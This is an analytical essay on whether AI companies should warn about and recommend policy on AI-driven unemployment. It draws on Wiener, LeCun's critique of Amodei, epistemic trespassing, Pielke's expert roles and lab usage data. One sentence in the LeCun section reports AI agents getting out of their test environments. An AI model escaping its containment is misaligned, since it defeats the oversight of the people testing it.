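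It is less clear that the duty to warn extends to choosing the remedy. The owner of a tanker that spills oil has to pay for the cleanup but doesn't get to rewrite the harbor rules. A lab can likewise pay for much of the remedy without advising Congress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggested steering business customers toward doing more with the staff they have, and perhaps paying a company's own employees long after their work had stopped producing economic value. He also told Axios that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me", which is closer to offering to pay than to setting policy.

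Olah himself made a similar distinction. He told the Vatican audience that every lab works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics who would say when the labs were failing. He included people's worries about the future of their work among the questions that a lab cannot answer. Sixteen days later, his company published a detailed plan for unemployment. His remarks and the plan are compatible up to a point, because he was talking about how people should live and the plan is mostly about how to support them. Amodei made the same distinction in June, when he wrote that policy can provide income and more time, but that society as a whole has to work out where people will find purpose.

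When a company warns about its own product, people may ask why it doesn't stop making it. Amodei answered in 2025 that nobody could stop the train, only steer it. The duty to warn depends heavily on that answer, because a company that could prevent the harm by stopping would do very little of what it owed if it only issued a warning.

### Wiener's letter to the auto workers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced the same problem in 1949. He had recently published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in machines and animals, and a leading industrial corporation asked for his advice on automatic control equipment. He refused, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to explain why.

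Wiener knew how to build what the company needed. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) described a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, operate machines, and use more sensors to check what the machines had done. Engineers could program it for different kinds of factory. Wiener wrote that the machine would lead to car assembly lines without employees. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had gone into the military.

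Wiener thought refusing was not enough because others would soon bring companies the same idea. He asked the union to form a policy and mentioned two options. It could help make the machines and put the profits into an organization run for the benefit of labor, which resembles the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed 77 years later. Or it could try to suppress the technology altogether. He promised to back the union either way and asked for nothing in return. Wiener went beyond a warning, but he left the choice to the people whose jobs were at stake. He had also turned down the work first, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling their models while warning about them.

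According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay from a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, Wiener's approaches to the unions never led to the coordinated planning he wanted. His contact with Reuther went beyond one letter, however, and SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists a folder of their correspondence at Wayne State University. The New York Times invited Wiener to write about the machine age in 1949 and asked for a rewrite, which he sent, but it never printed the article. A scholar found the article in his university's archives in December 2012, according to *Norbert Wiener*, a post by dusan (2013) on the website Monoskop.

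Wiener was right that automation would replace factory workers. In the first wave, which began to cut factory employment in the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. The unemployment crisis he predicted did not follow. In 1969, twenty years after his letter to Reuther, American unemployment averaged about 3.5%. He had also warned that a war could bring mass unemployment within two years, but two years after the Korean War began in June 1950, the rate was about 3%.

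The essay on Wiener traces his error to economics, saying he overlooked how workers move into other jobs when machines make one kind of work cheaper. Some readers objected that Wiener was predicting what would happen once machines could replace the average human brain, which they had not yet done. That defense is hard to reconcile with the letter to Reuther, in which Wiener gave dates. But it matters for the present debate, since Amodei expects AI to do roughly what those readers thought Wiener had in mind. In any case, the warning would have been worth heeding in Detroit. Even though no national crisis arrived, a union with ten years' notice could have bargained over retraining and severance for those 160,000 members.

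### The costs of silence and delay

Unlike Wiener, AI labs have machines to sell, and they advertise them whether or not they also warn about them. If their executives keep their doubts private, the public hears only the advertising. Axios reported in 2025 that other leading AI executives had privately told its reporters what Amodei was willing to say on the record. In the June essay, Amodei rejected the popular industry view that AI needs better marketing. He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that public concern in response to openness is democratic accountability working properly.

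People outside the AI labs can also warn about job losses. When Amodei spoke to Axios, Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, was already predicting that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 campaign. A warning from a company that makes the technology is harder to dismiss, but it can also work as an advertisement, because an employer may want software that does the work of half its junior staff. Either way, a lab can correct a one-sided pitch by providing warnings and data about the drawbacks, and it can do this without taking a position on policies such as wage insurance.

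A better argument for recommending policy is that legislation is slow. By Amodei's account, a law can take several years to pass, while AI needed only four to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If lawmakers wait until the damage is obvious and then take three years to pass a bill, people who lose their jobs at the start of that period will go three years without the help it provides.

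But Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It passed a $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020. States were slower to pay it because their claims systems were old, which suggests that administrative preparation most needs an early start. There may also be more time to prepare for AI's effects on jobs than for its effects on hacking. Amodei expects AI that could do most jobs to arrive in much less than five years, but he allowed up to five for the effect on entry-level office work because many firms are slow to adopt new technology.

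Acting early has its own risk, which kept Anthropic from asking for detailed AI laws in 2023 and 2024. People can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had run into it with its own safety rules. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, he warned, trivial items can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a law than Anthropic does to rewrite its rules. A jobs law drafted now for programmers might miss a wave of layoffs among insurance clerks. This risk is a good reason to recommend measures that work whichever occupation suffers, such as better statistics, faster claims systems and benefits that extend automatically when unemployment rises. It does not help in choosing between a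 tax on tokens and a tax on capital gains.

### Filling a vacuum

OpenAI justified its April paper partly by the size of the change it expected, writing that incremental policy updates would not be enough as the world moved toward superintelligence. It invited people to challenge its ideas or choose among them through the democratic process, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. Altman compared the scale of the change to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, two earlier periods of American social reform, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI also admitted in the paper that "no one knows exactly how this transition will unfold" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*). That uncertainty is a better reason to offer several policy options than to endorse one.

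The New Deal is a useful comparison because business leaders helped shape it. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, published a plan for unemployment and old-age insurance in 1931. Three years later he sat on the council that advised the Roosevelt administration on what became the Social Security Act. But union leaders and members of the public sat on the same council, and elected politicians wrote the law.

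Some people outside the labs have welcomed OpenAI's paper. Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, blamed politicians of both parties for leaving the big questions to the companies causing the disruption. He found the paper more comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced, though he expected Big Tech's proposals to serve its own interests first. He wrote that politicians had to turn the vision into policies for the general interest, so even he saw the company as only starting the conversation. The AI researcher Nick Vincent responded enthusiastically on the day the paper came out. In *"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other*, Vincent (2026) hoped that the industry and researchers would take many of the ideas seriously. His praise was for the ideas, and doesn't show that he wanted an AI company to be the one proposing them.

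On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making the decisions about AI. Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, and he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). A company that sends a proposal to Congress leaves the decision with elected people, so the exchange is an argument against recommending policy only if nobody else has a plan and lawmakers must choose among the companies' proposals. The vacuum that Gardels described therefore gives labs a reason to speak but also makes their influence more worrying. Sanders's bill and Searchlight's objections to OpenAI's plan have filled it somewhat since he wrote.

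Neither Amodei nor Altman trained as an economist, but their companies can hire economists. Anthropic has an Economic Advisory Council, and its Institute employs economists. Anton Korinek joined the company on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI, where she had studied AI's social and economic impacts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Anthropic also published a review of the evidence on retraining programs, written by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff.

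This answers part of the complaint. Readers can check a policy paper that cites studies, regardless of who signs it, and Anthropic's plan cites several studies that count against its own suggestions. But this answer doesn't cover a number that a chief executive gives in an interview. A company also picks the economists and the questions. Anthropic's plan relies at two points on work that Korinek wrote before he joined the company. That work may well be right, but readers who see his name in the plan should know that he now works for Anthropic. Hiring economists improves a lab's recommendations and gives readers a reason to take them more seriously, but it doesn't explain why the lab should make recommendations at all.

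### Unemployment as a safety problem

The last argument for speaking out would make jobs part of a safety lab's own subject. Amodei holds that democracy depends on the economy needing most people's work. Workers can strike and governments rely largely on taxes from wages, so people with power have to take ordinary citizens into account. If AI did most of the work, citizens would lose that leverage, and a few very rich people could steer the government, including its rules for AI. Amodei noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk's had already passed that, at roughly $700 billion.

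Public anger could do damage sooner than lost leverage would. Amodei warned billionaires that if they refused to support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". In June he also said he feared that concern about AI would turn into violence, and he attributed public hostility to data centers partly to economic worry.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Unemployment in the early 1930s was disastrous in both the United States and Germany, but only Germany lost its democracy. American pensioners have little leverage as workers, yet politicians are afraid to cut Social Security. Pensioners are a minority, however, and the country still needs everyone else's work. No democracy has had most of its adults in the pensioners' position, so Amodei's claim remains a plausible conjecture.

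The argument should also be limited to harm that AI itself causes. High rents and failing schools can destabilize a government too, and a lab that treated every such problem as AI safety would soon have a position on nearly every political issue.

Within that limit, the argument supports some policies more than others. If the danger is that people lose their leverage, a universal basic income solves only part of the problem, because it provides income but leaves recipients dependent on whoever controls the payments. Measures that keep people in work would do more to preserve their bargaining power, as would public shares with voting rights, like those in Sanders's bill.

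## The case for leaving economics to economists

Most of these reasons for speaking out assume that AI companies can judge what their products will do to employment. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern machine learning, thinks they cannot. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

### LeCun against Amodei

In mid-April 2026 LeCun responded on X to a six-month-old clip of Amodei on Fox News. In the clip, Amodei worried that AI would soon replace entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and technology and perhaps cause a serious employment crisis, according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*. LeCun wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market. He told people to ignore Sam Altman on the subject too, as well as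 LeCun himself and the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He said they should listen instead to economists who had spent their careers on the question, such as Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* reported that other users argued back. One pointed out that the clip was old, and LeCun replied that it was "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous". Another brought up Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. LeCun answered that one laureate's mistake did not make all economists wrong. To a user who thought AI was different because it could replace human agency, he said that technology had always eliminated some professions and had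 never caused long-term mass unemployment. He thought that people who saw AI as an exception were deluded or had an interest in magnifying their own work. On 20 April LeCun (2026) added that he loved Hinton but that Hinton understood the subject "even less than Dario".

In May LeCun repeated the advice to ignore chief executives and called the idea that AI would erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid", Axios reported in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. Amodei's 20% was the top of a range he forecast for unemployment, not the share of jobs lost. If unemployment rose from 4.3% to 10% and nobody stopped looking for work, about 6% of jobs would disappear, and at 20% unemployment about 16% would. That would still be a catastrophe, and LeCun would presumably reject those figures too.

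By October LeCun was telling Fortune that Amodei was "completely deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that the interview also covered AI agents that had got out of their test environments. LeCun blamed this on leaky containment, a subject that, unlike economics, is within his own field.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to Amodei on other grounds in 2025. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and jobs, and attributed three beliefs to him: that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction* quotes Huang as saying that the last belief "explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang was questioning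 Amodei's motive rather than his competence, and his argument contains no evidence about employment. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's June 2026 plan, in which any rules on the pace of displacement would bind every firm. Huang isn't a labor economist either, and Nvidia does better if more companies build AI.

LeCun's point about competence is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on his insults. Amodei's forecast made headlines because he builds AI, but much of it required labor economics. Someone who reads "20% unemployment" in a headline can't tell how much of the forecast came from his expertise and how much was guesswork.

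### When judging outside one's field is a mistake

Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) gives the philosophical version of LeCun's complaint. It defines epistemic trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the idea and did not find the effects he had promised. Makers of vitamin C tablets helped pay for his campaign and earned fortunes from it.

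Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill to interpret it, to answer the field's questions reliably. The difficult cases are questions that draw on several fields, which he calls hybridized. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, requires paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Someone who answers such a question from within one field, knowing that another has relevant evidence, has a reason to be less confident, because although the answer may still be right, they did not reach it reliably.

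Ballantyne thinks people can properly investigate questions outside their competence, so long as they don't hold confident opinions about them, and he suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions. A critical blog post, Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, overlooks this when it treats his essay as an argument for staying in one's intellectual lane. But its author also asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That question is awkward for LeCun, because how far AI will raise unemployment is a hybridized question, and labor economists are experts on only part of it. A labor economist who confidently answers the whole question without knowing what the models will be able to do is also trespassing.

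### A lab leader's defences

Ballantyne examines three arguments that would let a trespasser stay confident, and concludes that people can rarely rely on any of them.

A trespasser may claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne says of astrology. Amodei could argue that economists learned what they know from machines that replaced particular skills, whereas AI replaces thinking in general. But when he softened his message in May 2026, he used the Jevons paradox, an idea from economics. And some economists, including Korinek and Suh, have modeled the case he worries about, in which machines can do nearly everything. He could reasonably say that economists haven't settled the matter, but not that they have nothing to contribute.

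A lab may also claim that its private knowledge of unreleased models is enough to settle the question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of that claim. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), between October 2025 and February 2026 the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the American economy. Most of the disagreement among the experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. So even if a lab could prove that its next model would be as capable as it expects, most of the argument about the economy would probably continue.

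The remaining defence is that skills transfer between fields. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment, a repeat of one from 1908, in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. One group first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys adjusted in fewer shots than the others, because the same principle still applied. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the children gave a number. One child added the animals together because that was what you did in problems like this.

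AI researchers are used to extrapolating from trends. More computing power and data have improved models fairly predictably, and forecasters who trusted the trend have often beaten those who didn't. That skill should help them predict what AI will be able to do. It transfers less well to employment, because people respond to the change while it is happening. Prices fall, customers buy more, managers redesign jobs and legislatures intervene. Ballantyne would want to see a record of good judgment in the new field, just as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to sit down and play. The labs' record on jobs is still short, and Altman has called his own economic predictions "probably bad".

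Levy and Varley are more generous to trespassers. They argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they also think a justified trespasser must know whom to defer to and take the field's opinions and debates very seriously.

Ballantyne similarly recommends never trespassing alone. You have better grounds for holding an answer if a colleague from the other field has tested it and thinks it sounds right. This is the best defence available to a lab, and it fits LeCun's joke that a tech chief executive knows about as much labor economics as the head of a Formula 1 team knows about thermodynamics, since the head of a racing team employs engineers, just as Anthropic employs economists.

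But the arrangement only works if the boss listens. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labor market. McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's prediction allowed up to five years, so this isn't quite a refutation of Amodei, although *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as one. Ballantyne also raises, but does not solve, the problem that an outsider can't easily tell whether the colleague represents the field. An economist who thought AI would change little might be less likely to join an AI company.

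A cautious expert can also make a claim conditional. Ballantyne allows this when the other field supplies the condition and the expert's own field supplies the conclusion. Job forecasts usually reverse this. In "If AI can do most office work by 2028, unemployment will reach 15%", a lab can assess the condition, but the conclusion belongs to economists. In June 2026, Amodei said that large and permanent losses of work would probably make long-term income support necessary. Both the condition and the conclusion of that claim fall outside computer science, so making it conditional is more careful but doesn't make him an expert on it.

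### What the five economists have said

Following LeCun's advice means finding out what his economists think, and their views don't add up to a simple rebuttal of Amodei.

In February 2026 Acemoglu and Autor, both at MIT, presented a paper, written with Simon Johnson, on AI that supports workers instead of displacing them. They warned that disruption was coming and that the United States was not on a path to prevent the worst of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). On 22 April, days after LeCun's post, Acemoglu told Business Insider that Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs did not convince him (MIT Stone Center, *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning*, 2026). Yet in a transcript dated 23 April (The Singju Post, 2026), he and Autor discuss with the comedian Jon Stewart how AI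 could disrupt white-collar work and what wage insurance might do about it.

Brynjolfsson, at Stanford, takes AI's near-term effects on jobs more seriously. Acemoglu calls him "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI", though the August 2026 revision of Brynjolfsson's study found a widening gap for young workers and no widespread displacement. In July Brynjolfsson and three other economists organized a statement called "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and could displace workers on a large scale. Acemoglu signed, as did the other directors of his MIT center, including Autor. According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, Acemoglu still doubted that AI would move as fast as its boosters claimed, but recent breakthroughs had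 worried him. By August he was saying that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless, and he wanted more redistribution and a stronger safety net. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) also reported that Acemoglu saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

Aghion and McAfee add to the range of views. In a 2020 study of French manufacturers, Aghion and his colleagues found that plants employed more people after they automated. In a 2014 book, McAfee and Brynjolfsson expected digital technology to bring both abundance and wider inequality, and they favored a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings.

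These economists disagree most sharply about how much AI will raise output. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. The same year Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at roughly 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade. Even the low end of that range compounds to about 8%, about twelve times Acemoglu's figure.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, in which eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Economists also disagree about what governments should do. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought it absurd to ask policymakers to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine.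 Acemoglu replied that the industry was in effect aiming to displace people from meaningful work, and that steering had to come first, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

Deferring to economists still rules some things out. Anyone who consulted them in 2026 would consider 20% unemployment by 2030 unlikely. The median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, economists included, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. They also expected a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with the aging of the population. The experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also liked a job guarantee and a universal basic income. On that evidence, Anthropic's proposals for 5% unemployment are closer to expert opinion than Altman's idea of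 paying every adult. But the forecasts in this literature differ, and a politician could find a distinguished economist to support almost any policy.

### Discouraged students and hasty layoffs

LeCun called the warnings destructive as well as wrong. He told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and even cause human extinction. He urged them to go to college and thought AI would increase demand for people with advanced degrees.

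He gave no data for this. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, found no research on how the warnings affect high school students. The nearest evidence is a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said AI made them anxious or angry, up from 22% a year earlier. That shows growing distress, but these young people may have been reacting to their own experience of AI, a friend's failed job search, or warnings about extinction rather than job losses. Angelo also cited a ZipRecruiter study in which new graduates were considering the trades, freelance work or starting a business. Graduates have reasons besides the forecasts to avoid office jobs, and becoming an electrician at 22 is not obviously a mistake.

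A better test would compare students who had heard the forecasts with similar students who hadn't, and track what they chose to study. Any change in their choices would have harmed them only if the forecasts were wrong. Angelo reported that 77% of the class of 2025 had found work within three months, compared with 63.3% a year earlier, which suggests that the fears were exaggerated at that point. If LeCun is wrong, his own advice will likewise harm the students who borrowed money for a degree because he reassured them.

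The other claimed harm is that employers cut staff or stop hiring because someone told them AI would soon do the work. There is at least some direct evidence for this. In December 2025 Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about a thousand executives, and far more of them reported making large job cuts in anticipation of AI than because of AI they were already using. These firms lose people they may turn out to need, and the workers lose their jobs even if the software never arrives. But the survey does not show who persuaded the executives, who could have been influenced by salespeople, consultants, investors or their own trials as well as by Amodei's interviews.

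Executives may also misreport their reasons for layoffs. LeCun called AI "a good scapegoat" and thought uncertainty over international trade was probably a much bigger cause. If he is right, the companies would have cut those jobs anyway, and the forecasts did a smaller harm by giving managers a respectable excuse. It would then be hard for him to blame the warnings for the same layoffs.

### What economists may not know

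Economists have a blind spot about the technology. Krugman's remark about the fax machine is a better example than LeCun allowed. It was an economist's judgment on an economic question, and it was wrong largely because he underestimated what people would do with the internet. Acemoglu's change of tone in 2026 is another example. He had argued for years that AI's effects would be modest, and he became more worried after the models improved, not after economists learned something new about labor markets. A lab that expected the improvement could have told him sooner.

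This reply supports telling economists about capabilities early, though the finding of Karger and colleagues limits how much that would settle. Still, the experts in that study did forecast substantial economic effects if progress were rapid, and the labs' views on how likely that is deserve consideration.

LeCun's reassurance is also a forecast from outside economics. He told Axios that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver productivity gains, that AI was "just another set of tools", and that mass unemployment would not follow. In April he asked people to ignore him on jobs, and that request would cover this forecast too. He also has a commercial interest. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reported that his new company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion to pursue a rival approach, in the belief that language models will never reach human-level reasoning.

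LeCun's best response would be that he is only repeating what economic historians have found: earlier machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment. That is a fair summary of the past. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI is another tool or a general substitute for human thinking, which economic history can't settle by itself. His claim that the models are "still not very good at reasoning" does belong to his own field, but it has not held up well. Three months later Acemoglu, the economist he had told people to listen to, was praising the way AI was producing mathematical proofs.

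Nusca (2026) reported in *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* that LeCun signed "We Must Act Now" in July. Signing a statement that economists had organized is a reasonable way of deferring to them. But the statement named large-scale job displacement as a risk and called on technology leaders, alongside economists and policymakers, to act.

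## The case for publishing evidence without recommending policy

The roughly 200 people who signed "We Must Act Now" made no specific request, as Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* observed, and left open what technology leaders should do. But Brynjolfsson told The New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities. AI labs could supply some of that data without taking a position on wage insurance or capital gains tax. They could also pay independent researchers to study what AI does to workers, and perhaps set out the policy options, while leaving the choice to others.

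Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, described his work in much this way at Harvard in September 2026. He said his team's research should help society make choices "that we shouldn't be the ones to unilaterally make", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a plan that recommended policies. The plan is compatible with his remark, since a company that recommends a law does not pass it, but the remark fits a more modest role than the one Anthropic had taken on.

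### Four roles for an expert

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles that scientists can play in policymaking in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Suppose a congressional committee is worried that AI will replace paralegals. A pure scientist publishes findings on what AI models can do with legal documents and takes no interest in how the committee uses them. A science arbiter answers the committee's factual questions, such as how many of a paralegal's tasks a model can complete today. An issue advocate urges the committee to pass wage insurance. An honest broker sets out the range of choices, including doing nothing, and explains the likely effects of each so that the members can decide according to their own values.

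Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate, and that the right one depends on whether people agree about the goal and how certain the facts are. In his easy case, a group learns that a tornado is coming. Everyone wants to survive, so reliable information about its path practically settles what to do, and the group needs only a pure scientist or an arbiter. His hard case is abortion, where no scientific finding would end the argument because people disagree about values. Experts who want to join such a debate have to choose between advocating and brokering. Pielke's main warning is about "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert presents a political preference as if the science required it.

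Job losses from AI mostly resemble the hard case, because the forecasts conflict and voters disagree about how much inequality to accept. A few parts of the problem are closer to the tornado case. Almost everyone wants unemployment offices' computers to keep working in a crisis, so a good study of how often they fail would leave little to argue about except the cost of fixing them.

AI labs already play all four roles. They publish technical research, and their staff answer lawmakers' questions about what models can do. Anthropic said it hoped its program in Britain and Europe would provide data and prompt some of the ideas, which is close to brokering. In its June 2026 plan, it advocated policies for the two lower levels of unemployment but listed options for the highest.

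However, Pielke was writing mainly about scientists, who seldom sell the product under discussion. He also thought a group with varied views could act as a broker more easily than one person could. He admired the Office of Technology Assessment, which laid out policy options for Congress until Congress closed it in 1995. A lab is a single party with a large interest in the outcome, so by Pielke's reasoning it would do better to supply a broker with facts than to act as one.

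### What usage data can show

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. Software sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by task, using the Labor Department's catalog of the tasks in each occupation. It also separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works through the task with Claude. In the first report, 57% of use counted as augmentation and 43% as automation, and workers in about 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. By October 2025, Anthropic was reporting that users had become more likely to delegate whole tasks. It would have been hard to detect that change so early with government surveys.

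Sorting conversations is less exact than the percentages make it look. Financial Express' *Did Anthropic's 'AI Labour Market' study fall short* summarizes criticism in Forbes of a March 2026 study in which Anthropic's economists combined these records with estimates of what language models could do in theory. A request to write a client email might come from a salesperson, a lawyer or someone in human resources. Some of the traffic that other companies' software sends to Claude may be tests rather than real work. Because the economists ignored very low usage, they might have counted an occupation that had just begun to use AI as not using it at all.

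A bigger limitation is that each company's records cover only its own customers. If accountants' use of Claude fell by half, Anthropic could not tell from its own records whether they had given up on AI or moved to ChatGPT. Software development made up 37% of the conversations in the first Index report. By contrast, a September 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming found that more than 70% of consumers' messages had nothing to do with work. Either company's records alone would give a misleading picture of what people do with AI.

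OpenAI has since studied its coding agent, Codex, which carries out longer tasks by itself. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, 98% of OpenAI's employees had used Codex in the previous month, compared with 17% of users at other organizations and 1% of individual users. In six months, the share of individual users who had made at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2% to 26%. The researchers saw the way OpenAI's employees work as a preview of how other firms would work, but those employees have unlimited use of Codex and can get advice from the people who built it, so other firms may take much longer to catch up, if they ever do.

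The newsletter also objected that the study mainly counted tokens. A coding agent uses more tokens per request than a chatbot, so the count can rise without more work getting done. A statistician also couldn't add OpenAI's tokens to Anthropic's conversations to get a national total. Common reporting rules for all AI labs, which Anthropic supports, would be more useful than reports that each company designs for itself.

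Labs also publish projections. In September 2026 Anthropic released three scenarios for the economy in 2030, with an interactive tool that "leaves out policy responses", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). This avoids advocacy, but lawmakers cannot use the tool to compare wage insurance with a basic income. The tool also calculates output only from what the economy can produce, leaving out the fact that people who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost other people their jobs. This omission probably makes the worst scenario look milder than it would be.

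### From options to recommendations

Anthropic came closest to acting as an honest broker in October 2025, when it published nine policy ideas, most of them from outside experts. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) matches the ideas to three scenarios, from modest disruption to dramatic job losses. The ideas include subsidies of $10,000 a year for employers that create trainee positions, a program for workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year, and a value-added tax, which every G7 country except the United States already has. Anthropic wrote that none of the ideas was a definitive recommendation.

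One of the nine was faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines, which Anthropic said it had "consistently advocated" and listed among the ideas worth considering in nearly any scenario. It also said that taxes on AI use and computing deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue. Anthropic stated both views openly, so neither was stealth advocacy, but a hurried reader could easily have mistaken its lobbying position on permits for another suggestion from the experts.

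By June 2026 Anthropic was recommending some of these ideas, along with others that had not been on the list:

| Measure | October 2025 paper | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training grants | Option | Recommended at about 5% unemployment |
| Tax breaks for keeping and retraining staff | Option | Recommended at about 5% |
| Aid for workers displaced by AI | Option | Recommended at about 10%, by industry |
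| Wealth funds and levies on AI use | Option | Still an option, for the highest level |
| Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Anthropic's existing position | Not included |
| Capital accounts for individuals | Not included | Main proposal at about 5% |
| Longer unemployment insurance | Not included | Main proposal at about 10% |

The last two rows are evidence that a list of options isn't necessarily neutral. The measures Anthropic put first in June were missing from the choices it had offered in October. Anthropic probably didn't leave them out deliberately, since it drew the list largely from proposals it had received. But lawmakers who relied on the October paper would not have found longer unemployment benefits in it, although Anthropic later called them the most tested way to support displaced workers.

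Whoever writes such a list also decides whom to ask. Four of the nine ideas had the support of economists on Anthropic's own Economic Advisory Council: Tyler Cowen on permits, Ioana Marinescu on aid for displaced workers, Anton Korinek on AI taxes and John Horton on value-added tax. They are serious economists who disagree about a good deal, but Anthropic chose them as members when it set up the council (Anthropic 2025). The list included taxes that could slow the adoption of AI, but no direct limits on how fast firms could replace workers. Anthropic also had to judge which ideas suited which scenario. It kept public wealth funds for the fastest-moving one, whereas Senator Sanders wants a fund now.

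The Congressional Budget Office shows how an official broker can reduce this problem. It regularly publishes lists of ways to cut the federal deficit, with an estimate of the savings and the arguments for and against each one, and recommends none of them. It still has to choose which options to include, but it answers to both parties in Congress and has no commercial interest in the policies. If it produced a similar volume on AI and work, labs could contribute data and economists could argue about the estimates.

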